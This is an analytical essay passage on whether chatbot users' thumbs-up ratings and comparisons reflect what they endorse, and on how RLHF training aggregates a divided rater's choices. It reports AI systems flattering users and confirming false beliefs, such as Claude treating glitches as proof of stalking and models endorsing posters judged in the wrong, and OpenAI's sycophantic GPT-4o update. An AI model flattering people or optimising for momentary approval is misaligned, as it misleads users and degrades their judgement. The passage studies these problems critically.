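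Researchers would therefore also need to ask the rater whether she feels torn. A single slider can't show this, because a score of 54 could mean that she finds a reply mediocre or that she loves one thing about it and hates another. Asking separately what is good and what is bad about the reply would distinguish these cases. But mixed feelings need not involve a second-order desire, so researchers would also have to ask whether she is happy to be moved by the desire that determined her rating. If she says no, a request for some constraint, such as a chatbot that can't flatter her, would support her answer.

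The questions about her feelings matter most for people who never reverse their choices. If the writer gives in to praise every evening and regrets it every time, her clicks are consistent and would pass Ghafouri and colleagues' tests.

The three datasets contain only some of this evidence:

| Evidence | PRISM | PluriHarms | Kidney study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item rated more than once | By chance | No | Six choices, twice per session |
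| Effects of timing | Time of each conversation | One task | Sessions on different days |
| Effects of wording | By chance | A few similar pairs | Only the order of presentation |
| Mood | No | No | No |
| Feeling torn | No direct question | No | A final question about how people settled difficult choices |
| Wish to be bound | No direct question | No | No |

PRISM comes closest to recording a wish to have one's later choices constrained. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write principles that an AI system should always follow, and to score how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. After each conversation, participants scored how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of reply. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest explanations more ordinary than inner conflict, including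 the topic of the conversation, the models on offer and the design of the task, though some participants may have been drawn to replies they had hoped not to prefer.

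## Do people give high ratings to answers they would not endorse later?

A person's ratings can be consistent with each other even if she regrets them, so researchers looking for regret must compare the ratings with something else, such as what she thinks of the answer two days later, what she did because of it, or how she is doing. Several groups have recently made such comparisons with real chatbots, and most found that people approve of answers that look worse by some other measure. But a person can approve of a bad answer without any inner conflict, because she may not know it is bad.

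### Thumbs-up in half a million conversations

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to study how often it might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values. They call all of this disempowerment. By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person in many situations, rather than momentary preferences. This is close to Watson's view of what makes a desire someone's own. They don't object to deference as such, since people sometimes hand over a decision and are happy with the result.

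A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are. The researchers therefore looked for conversations with the potential to distort them, or to distort the user's beliefs or actions:

- **Beliefs.** Claude confirms something doubtful. In severe cases, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that someone was stalking the user.
- **Value judgements.** The user lets Claude decide what is right, for example whether her partner is "toxic" and whether she must leave him.
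- **Actions.** The user hands over a personal decision, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude wrote word for word.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. In tests, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because mild and moderate are only one level apart and the main results depend on where the line between them falls.

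Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, which was more common than severe potential for any other kind of harm. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall, as did those with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements or actions. The pattern was similar across subjects.

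This doesn't show that users preferred these answers to better ones, because nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Suppose 100 users are fond of Claude and give it a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while another 100 give it one 60% of the time, and neither group's ratings depend on what Claude says. If Claude flatters 80 of the fond users and 20 of the others, the flattering conversations get 76% approval and the rest get 64%, even though flattery didn't affect anyone's rating. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. Anthropic also points out that people are more likely to leave feedback on conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

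Sharma and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion, which seems right. If users had noticed these features and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower, so a developer who relied on thumbs-up clicks would have had no warning.

The users mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?". The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. Someone who is glad to defer resembles the willing rater, so she has no hidden regret about her thumbs-up, even if an observer thinks the habit is bad for her.

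### Users who regretted it and users who didn't

In some transcripts, the harm seemed to have already happened. Users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, relatives or former partners, and then told Claude they regretted it. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

Ratings stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

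The researchers' summaries of the regretful conversations include the remark "it wasn't me". This may be the closest example in any of these studies to a user disowning the desire she acted on, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving. But she may have meant only that the message didn't sound like her. The summaries also paraphrase what people wrote, to protect their privacy, so the exact wording is weak evidence.

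Anthropic describes a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The ratings are weaker evidence of such a gap than this description suggests, because the researchers compared ratings from different users and didn't follow anyone from approval to regret. The low approval also partly results from how they found the cases. The signs they looked for included expressions of regret, and a user who has just told Claude that she regrets its advice is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Users who regretted the advice but didn't say so would have remained among those who seemed satisfied.

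Such cases were also rare. In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations showed signs of regretted or misaligned actions and 0.048% showed signs of adopted false beliefs. The researchers found no distorted value judgements in that sample, so the low approval for that category in the rated sample may be based on few conversations.

If a developer had asked the users with false beliefs to rate the answers again a week later, many would presumably have approved again, perhaps more warmly, so later ratings may not correct earlier ones. Whether a person would endorse her rating later is a different question from whether she would endorse it if she knew the truth, and for the most misled users the two answers can be opposite.

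### Would a reward model favour the same answers?

Developers don't usually train a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks alone. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user, for example, asking what to do or seeking confirmation of a claim. They kept the 360 most likely to elicit a disempowering answer from a model instructed to give one.

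Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus 4.5 marked which answers were disempowering. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from a small set, then repeated this with larger sets. Picking from a larger set gives the reward model's scores more influence over the result. The share of disempowering answers among those picked would therefore grow with the size of the set if the reward model tended to score them higher than other answers, and shrink if it tended to score them lower.

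The share hardly changed. The users' clicks would suggest a reward model that strongly favors disempowering answers, but this one neither strongly favored nor discouraged them. The flat average could hide opposite preferences on different prompts, since the reward model sometimes scored a disempowering answer above an available alternative. The researchers also found answers that had received different marks for no apparent reason, and such errors would make a real preference harder to detect. The 360 prompts were not typical of what people ask, either.

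The result doesn't show what human raters would have chosen. A reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness reflects more than what pleased people, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to compare the 32 answers.

### Asking the same people again

A more direct way to look for regret is to ask a person about the same answer twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a browser extension called BITE. When a user finishes a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine practical subjects, such as travel, homework or relationships, BITE prompts her to rate it on several five-point scales. It then monitors her Gmail. If she opens an email on the same subject that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the conversation again and prompts her to say whether she would now rate it differently.

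Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a follow-up rating, on average 44 hours after the first rating. About 69% of what it recorded concerned homework and assignments.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
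| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Opinions mostly got worse on all five qualities, counting a rise in harmfulness as a worse opinion of the answer. The p-value is the chance of seeing a shift at least this large if there were no real tendency in either direction. Only the p-value for trust is below the usual threshold of .05.

The p-values look strange beside the counts. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, they would be about as likely to all go the same way by luck as 29 coin tosses, and the p-value would be tiny. But the researchers' test, in its usual approximation, gives .068 for four people who all moved in the same direction. The researchers probably averaged each participant's ratings before running the test, which was sensible, because ten changes by one disappointed student aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. For the same reason, the 71 follow-ups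 are evidence about eight people at most. If there were no real change, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05.

Some of the fall in ratings may not be due to reflection. A participant who started at five out of five could only stay there or go down. The follow-up question asked participants whether they would change their minds, which may have prompted them to look for faults. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that participants knew they were in a study and may have judged more critically than usual. They present the results as exploratory, and as a demonstration that BITE can capture second thoughts. BITE did that well, but a larger study is needed to establish the size and direction of the changes.

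### New information or a different desire?

The interviews are more useful here than the averages because participants explained why they had changed their minds. One had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy. A colleague told her the policy had been repealed, and she confirmed this elsewhere. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

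These people wanted a correct answer on both occasions, and their ratings changed because they had learned whether the answer was correct. In the terms used earlier, they were ignorant rather than divided when they gave the first rating.

One participant came closer to the writer's situation. She said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how affirming chatbots are, and that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". She had become warier of a type of response she had been inclined to accept, though nothing about any particular answer had changed. But she may only have learned that praise from a chatbot is poor evidence of quality. She didn't say she had enjoyed the praise while wishing she didn't.

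Suppose the writer gives answer A five out of five in the evening and two out of five the next day. Several things could have happened in between:

- **She found out about the flaw.** Her editor pointed it out, and she realised that A had praised a draft that didn't work. If she had known in the evening, she would have given A a two straight away.
- **She was divided from the start.** She knew about the flaw in the evening, enjoyed the praise anyway and wished it had less of a hold on her. The two expresses a wish that she already had when she gave the five.
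- **Her preference changed.** She was content with the praise in the evening and woke up in a sterner mood, with no new information and no earlier wish to be different.

All of these produce the same pair of ratings. A researcher could rule out new information by telling her about the flaw before the first rating. If she still gave A a five, and then a two the next day, learning about the flaw couldn't explain the change. To distinguish a long-standing conflict from a change of mood, the researcher would have to ask her in the evening whether she was happy to be moved by the praise. BITE didn't control what people learned between the ratings or ask about the desires behind those ratings.

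Later ratings have problems too. Hindsight bias makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were, so a traveller whose train was cancelled may give a low rating to an itinerary that was sensible when the chatbot suggested it. A later rating can also overcorrect for present bias, as in the earlier example, by giving too little weight to a pleasure that is over. The writer knows more when giving the second rating, but no longer has all the same things at stake.

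### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Experiments avoid the problem of fond users attracting more flattery, because researchers decide which kind of answer people get. The strongest experimental evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested how often 11 AI models sided with users. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases on average.

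In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who got the supportive chatbot were afterwards about one point more convinced that they were in the right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses just under half a point higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

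Cheng and colleagues asked another 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. The replies were either warm or machine-like, and participants were led to think they came from either a person or an AI. Participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but neither the tone nor the supposed source significantly changed how much agreement swayed their judgement. The agreement itself, rather than a friendly manner, seems to have swayed them.

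These results show that what people rate highly can affect them in ways they didn't ask for. It is less certain that the effects are bad for them. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence was probably a mistake. No one judged who was right in the 800 real conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them. The researchers also measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

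It is also unclear how much participants liked agreement and how much they disliked criticism. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Someone who rates agreement five and disapproval four may dislike criticism without liking flattery much.

Most of these participants may have felt no inner conflict. Many described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that they didn't recognise its agreement as flattery. The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, information that might have led participants to rate them lower.

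Cheng and colleagues' question about using the chatbot again also measures something different from their question about quality. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it. A person with an addiction may increasingly want a drug while enjoying it less. A thumbs-up is probably closer to liking, and a return visit is closer to wanting. In these experiments, both rose after a single conversation, but they could diverge over months of use. Neither shows what a person endorses, since she may like and want something but wish she didn't.

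### Learning more and liking it less

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It Is People Who Choose the AI That Agrees"), describes a newer experiment by Hall and Hart, which *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thoughts, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its usual settings.

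People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot was about as appealing and enjoyable as the validating one, and prompted about as little thought.

This gap appears even without hindsight, when users answer different questions about the same conversation. They would favour the validating chatbot if asked whether they enjoyed the conversation, but the challenging one if asked whether they learned anything. When a website offers only a thumbs-up, each user has to decide which question she is answering.

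People can feel they have learned something without learning it, though, and a chatbot that keeps asking questions will naturally get longer replies. Each participant also used only one chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred validation while believing that a challenge would teach them more. Some people may have enjoyed being agreed with and thought they had learned a lot, while others may have been irritated by a challenge but admitted that it made them think. Only the second group sounds like the writer reading answer B.

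Hall and Hart lean towards the view that chatbots became agreeable because people like validation. Lee goes further and treats agreeable AI as the accumulated result of users' choices. The ordinary chatbot resembled the validating one, which fits this explanation. But the experiment measured how people react to a finished chatbot, not how it came to behave that way, and companies choose which user reactions to train on.

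### Following advice without benefiting from it

Another possible check on a rating is whether people's lives improve. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, compared people who discussed personal problems with a chatbot to people who talked to one about hobbies and interests. This helps separate the effect of the advice from the temporary lift in mood that any pleasant chat can give. They found that people readily followed the advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

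Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran a longitudinal randomised trial of relationships between people and AI, in which they distinguished wanting from liking. Sharma and colleagues report that neither this trial nor one by Luettgau and colleagues showed a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being.

People who follow advice presumably think well of it at the time, so these trials are a further reason not to treat approval as a measure of benefit. They are not evidence of regret, because someone can remain glad she took advice that made no difference to her well-being. Finding no benefit is also different from finding harm, and a trial can miss a benefit that is small or that only some people receive.

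### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, showed the limits of immediate approval. Users' approval influenced the update at two stages. During training, it did so through the reward signal from users' clicks described earlier. Then, before the general release, OpenAI tried the finished model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company says it launched the model anyway because the results from users and automated tests were good. It later called the launch the wrong decision, and its first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

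Using approval to test a model matters as much as using it to train one, because the test is supposed to catch mistakes made in training. A trial with users can't do that if it relies on the same kind of reaction as the training did, since a model that has learned to please people in the moment will do well in it. The expert testers were instead judging whether the model was behaving as it should.

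The users who complained about the flattery may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up or enjoyed the trial version, so the episode does not show that millions of people changed their minds. Some people may have disliked the update from the first conversation, and others may have been sorry to see it go. OpenAI withdrew the update based on its own judgement as well as its users' reactions.

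### How much of this is inner conflict?

The four main studies each lack something that another has:

| Study | Same person rated twice? | Researchers decided which kind of answer people got? | Asked whether people endorsed the desire behind their rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No, but some users volunteered regret |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
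| Cheng and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Hall and Hart | No | Yes | None reported |

Together, these findings are good evidence that people's approval in the moment is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is good for them, at least on personal subjects. The main evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which show that agreement raises people's ratings of a chatbot and changes how they see their own conduct. The thumbs-up data suggest that something similar happens in ordinary use, where people have real decisions to make.

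There is much less evidence that people come to disagree with their own ratings. It comes mainly from eight users of a browser extension and from rare conversations in which someone expressed regret. Many people who approved of bad answers would probably have kept approving of them, because they never found out what was wrong.

There is hardly any direct evidence of people whose second-order desires oppose the ones that determine their ratings, but none of these studies was designed to find such people, so they may be common. To look for them, researchers could show participants both a flattering and a critical answer and tell them what the flattering one leaves out. After participants rated the answers, the researchers would ask which desire they wished had moved them, and ask again a few days later. A participant who picked the flattering answer and said both times that she wished she hadn't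 would be in the writer's position. If she was glad of her choice both times, she would be a willing rater, even if the researchers disapproved of it.

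## What does training learn from a rater in two minds?

Nobody knows how many users resemble the writer, but the standard Bradley-Terry formula shows what training would learn from her ratings. Suppose she compares answers A and B many times. In 70% of her ratings she wants reassurance and always picks A, the praise. In the other 30% she is thinking about the book and always picks B, the criticism. The formula gives A a reward that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's.

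The writer never has the slight, constant preference for praise that this gap represents. She always chooses A when she wants reassurance and B when she is thinking about the book. A reward model that took into account which desire was active would need a huge gap in favour of A on some evenings and in favour of B on the others.

### How a mild preference becomes constant praise

Developers next train the chatbot to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result of doing this perfectly. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(s × reward), where s measures how hard the training pushes. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the writer's gap of 0.85 has these effects:

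| Strength of training (s) | How often the chatbot praises | How often she gets what she wants at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 69% |
| No penalty for straying | 100% | 70% |

With s at 1, the chatbot reproduces her 70/30 split, but it can't tell which evening is which, so it often praises her when she wants criticism and criticises her when she wants praise. Constant praise suits her more often, and it is the best the chatbot can do if the aim is to satisfy whichever desire she has at the time without knowing which that is. Training that produces constant praise therefore hasn't malfunctioned. But the desire that controlled three clicks in ten then has no influence, and it may be the one she endorses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly argues that when a group does the rating, training without the penalty settles on one answer, so the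 result can't reflect a lack of consensus.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe such mixtures more generally. They suppose that a rater has a different set of rewards in each state of mind, so the data contain an average of her choices across those states. They focus on paid annotators who work under strain. The effects of these states shrink as ratings accumulate if the states vary independently around a stable preference, but not if the conditions of rating keep pushing people towards one state.

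This matters for the writer because the 70% measures how often she wants reassurance when she gives a rating, not how often she wants it overall. If a website always asks for a rating just after she has read a compliment, she might want reassurance in 70% of her ratings but during only 40% of her working week. Another year of clicks would give a more precise estimate of the same 0.85. Adding other users wouldn't help if the website also asked them just after a compliment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on the size of such effects.

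A writer who really did have a mild, steady preference for praise would also pick A 70% of the time. Two ratings from the same sitting could distinguish her from the divided writer, provided that the divided writer's mood lasts for both:

| | Mild, steady preference | In two minds |
|---|---|---|
| Picks praise both times | 49% | 70% |
| Picks one of each | 42% | 0% |
| Picks criticism both times | 9% | 30% |

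Halpern and colleagues report the equivalent result for populations. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Researchers can identify the different types of voter if each person makes two comparisons, under some assumptions about how people choose.

### Why training counts votes the way Borda did

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her instructions or the day of the week. The writer's current desire fits the definition. They proved that standard training combines hidden contexts by Borda count, the voting rule discussed earlier in connection with parts. An answer's Borda count here is its chance of winning a comparison,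 averaged over all the answers it could face. The answer with the higher count gets the higher reward.

The proof is short. Training adjusts each reward until the penalty stops falling. At that point, each answer's total predicted wins across its comparisons equal its actual wins. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted wins, so an answer that actually wins more often must end up with a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

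To see what this does to the writer, add an answer D, which tears her draft apart. (Answer C, the balanced one, is not on offer.) Suppose that in 60% of her ratings she wants reassurance and ranks the answers A, B, D. In the other 40% she wants to be pushed and ranks them B, D, A. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
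| A (praise) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (criticism) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| D (harsh criticism) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and D head to head, but B has the highest Borda count because it always beats D. If A's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.3 for B and −1.2 for D. The reward model predicts that she would choose B over A 58% of the time, but she chooses A over B 60% of the time. More data wouldn't correct this error, because no set of three rewards can fit all three comparisons.

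Training now favours the criticism, but it would have favoured A without D, even though D doesn't change how she ranks A against B in either mood. Adding more flattery to the data could make training favour A again. Suppose the developers add near-copies of A, and she ranks them where she ranks A and chooses at random between them and A. Each near-copy adds 0.5 to A's total and only 0.4 to B's, so two produce a tie at 2.2, and three put A ahead by 2.7 to 2.6.

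Near-copies are common because chatbots tend to produce the same few types of answer in different words. A chatbot that already often opens with a compliment could therefore tilt the comparisons towards compliments. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that resemble many others, though someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

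Other ways of handling the same clicks give different results. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which amounts to ranking answers by the number of contests they win. A would then come first with two wins. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, looks for a chatbot whose answers hold up best against any rival's, without reducing each answer to a score. Here it would also choose A every time, since A beats every other answer. It would mix its answers only if none beat all the others, as in the cycle among the writer's parts, and even then the mix would be random and wouldn't follow her mood.

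The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, random pairings and a separate reward for every answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. That result helps little here, because the writer's label for a pair would depend on her mood when she rated it. Real reward models have to generalise, so changing one answer's reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them.

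### Why strong desires count no more than weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns from their ratings to leave the grants out. Low-income students may then lose their chance to afford college, while the majority is only spared a little boredom.

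The same thing can happen within one person. Here are two writers, with invented values for how much each answer is worth to them:

| | Wants reassurance (70%) | Wants a better book (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer: praise | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| First writer: criticism | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Second writer: praise | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Second writer: criticism | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

On average, the first writer gains more from criticism and the second gains much more from praise, but they click identically. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, however many it has. They also show that ordinary training does get that ranking right when the hidden context affects every answer like random noise of the same kind. Tiredness that makes a rater equally erratic about everything might qualify, but a craving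 for praise doesn't, since it raises the value of some answers and not others.

Giving more weight to stronger preferences wouldn't necessarily serve the writer better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and a craving often feels most urgent when she is least inclined to endorse it.

### Learning a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that A wins is

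P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a given point. The spread doesn't represent a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as ratings accumulate.

With only answers A and B to compare, this model wouldn't reveal the writer's conflict. Her 70% requires the fraction inside the brackets to be about 0.52, which fits a small gap with a small spread as well as a large gap with a large spread. Comparisons with answer D help. In the earlier example, she picked A over B as often as she picked A over D, although she always picked B over D. This pattern would occur if A's value varied widely, so the model can fit A with a large spread and B and D with small ones.

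Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public set of ratings from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't include which criterion they had used. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% after training on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop is a sign that something hidden was affecting the ratings.

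They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The new models did no better when the researchers compared mean scores. But when they compared pessimistic scores, taken from near the bottom of each answer's range, the rate fell to 20% for one version and 13% for another. Accuracy at predicting which answer people found more helpful was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

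Pessimism works well there because the safe answer should be chosen when helpfulness and safety conflict. It is less obviously right for the writer, because it would steer the chatbot away from anything she hates in any mood. That could mean a balanced answer like C or a bland, uninformative one. A large spread is a reason to look at an answer more closely, but it could come from one divided person or from two people who disagree. It also doesn't show which of her moods she would prefer the chatbot to follow.

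### When more use leaves the user worse off

So far the writer's moods have simply taken turns. Kleinberg and colleagues, who told the story of the party guest and the potato chips, also built a mathematical model in which one side of a person can override the other. Their user looks at a series of items, such as videos. An impulsive system reacts first, and if an item hooks it, she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise a forward-looking system decides whether to stay. In the writer's case, an item could be another round of comments from the chatbot. The model has four quantities:

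- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking system while she still has a use for more.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still has a use for more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. She first gets something out of each item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she gains nothing more, but stays until an item fails to hook her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. So if she visits at all:

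Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1. The table shows what happens when a company changes its chatbot in different ways:

| | v | q | p | Length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays useful for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

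All three changes lengthen the average visit from five items to eight, but only the first makes her better off. A company that measured only length, and took longer visits as a sign of satisfaction, would count all three as equal improvements. In the last row, she has no inner conflict, and the chatbot just spreads its advice over more replies than necessary. Long visits that leave people worse off therefore don't prove that users are divided.

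If the company kept making the original chatbot more moreish, her visits would get longer. When p reached 5/6, the average visit would last ten items and bring her no net benefit. Beyond that, the average visit would be a net loss, so she would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users delete their accounts.

This prediction depends on her knowing what an average visit does for her. A writer who underestimated her weakness might keep returning. The model also assumes that the forward-looking system's preferences are her real ones, which it can't establish. And moreishness isn't always bad, because up to a point content can become more valuable as it becomes harder to resist.

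### What a little extra data can add

A company may have a record of every visit but only a few thousand survey answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the survey answers to find out what kind of content the company has, and then deciding how far to trust the visit records. If people who stay longer also report being more satisfied, visit length may be a reasonable guide to satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with visit length at first but falls on longer visits, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

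The company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If the writer wanted five items and consumed eight, the company could infer from the excess of three that p is 0.75. The same question wouldn't detect padding, because a user of the padded chatbot wants all eight items. Minimizing regret would also be unwise, because a chatbot that nobody uses would meet that goal.

A company can gather some evidence without asking users anything. If visits get longer while fewer people choose to visit, the content may be hooking those who remain. An enforced pause returns control to the forward-looking system, so if many people leave at the pause, they were probably staying on impulse. If more people choose to switch on such pauses as the company optimises for use, that suggests its changes are making users worse off. Autoplay has the opposite effect to a pause, so if it increases viewing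 of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

### Ratings and continued use

In this model, the user can continue a conversation without deciding to. A rating takes a separate action, which gives her forward-looking system a chance to affect what she does. If the writer stayed for eight rounds of compliments and then clicked thumbs-down, her rating would be better evidence of what she endorses than the length of her visit. But she could also click thumbs-up as impulsively as she continues the conversation.

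Users also choose when to rate, which creates further problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, describes models that predicted whether a user would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, both predictions agreed closely with the developers' ordinary reward model, but the developers concluded that neither was suitable as a direct training target.

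Users often gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the model that predicted thumbs-up clicks favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodnights, which rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative signals differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by identifying the activity instead of the quality of the reply. Models also relied too heavily on how happy the user already seemed. After direct training failed, the developers kept these predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

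These problems would affect the ratings of even a user who wholeheartedly wanted good answers, and they would make a divided user's ratings harder still to interpret.

### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that more data on what people do would not solve this. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has compromised with himself by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags are always empty and starts ordering large ones. It predicts his eating very well, and by acting on that prediction it undoes his compromise.

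Predicting what someone will do is a different task from working out what they want. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors compare the second task to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long an echo takes to return, but needs to know how sound travels through water to turn that time into a distance. Similarly, a developer needs a theory of how desires lead to clicks to infer desires from clicks.

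The problem also affects experts. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A system trained to predict what radiologists write will learn both their tired and their fresh judgements, and its developers usually don't record how long each radiologist had been working. The same problem applies to an annotator's last rating of the day.

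### Why behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this difficulty a mathematical form. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she gets from wanting to acting, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation:

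p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given is compatible with every R.

Suppose the writer always picks praise in the evening and criticism in the morning. All of these explanations fit every click she will ever make:

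| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Criticism | Well in the morning, badly in the evening |
| Praise | Well in the evening, badly in the morning |
| Whatever she picks at the time | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she picks | As badly as possible |
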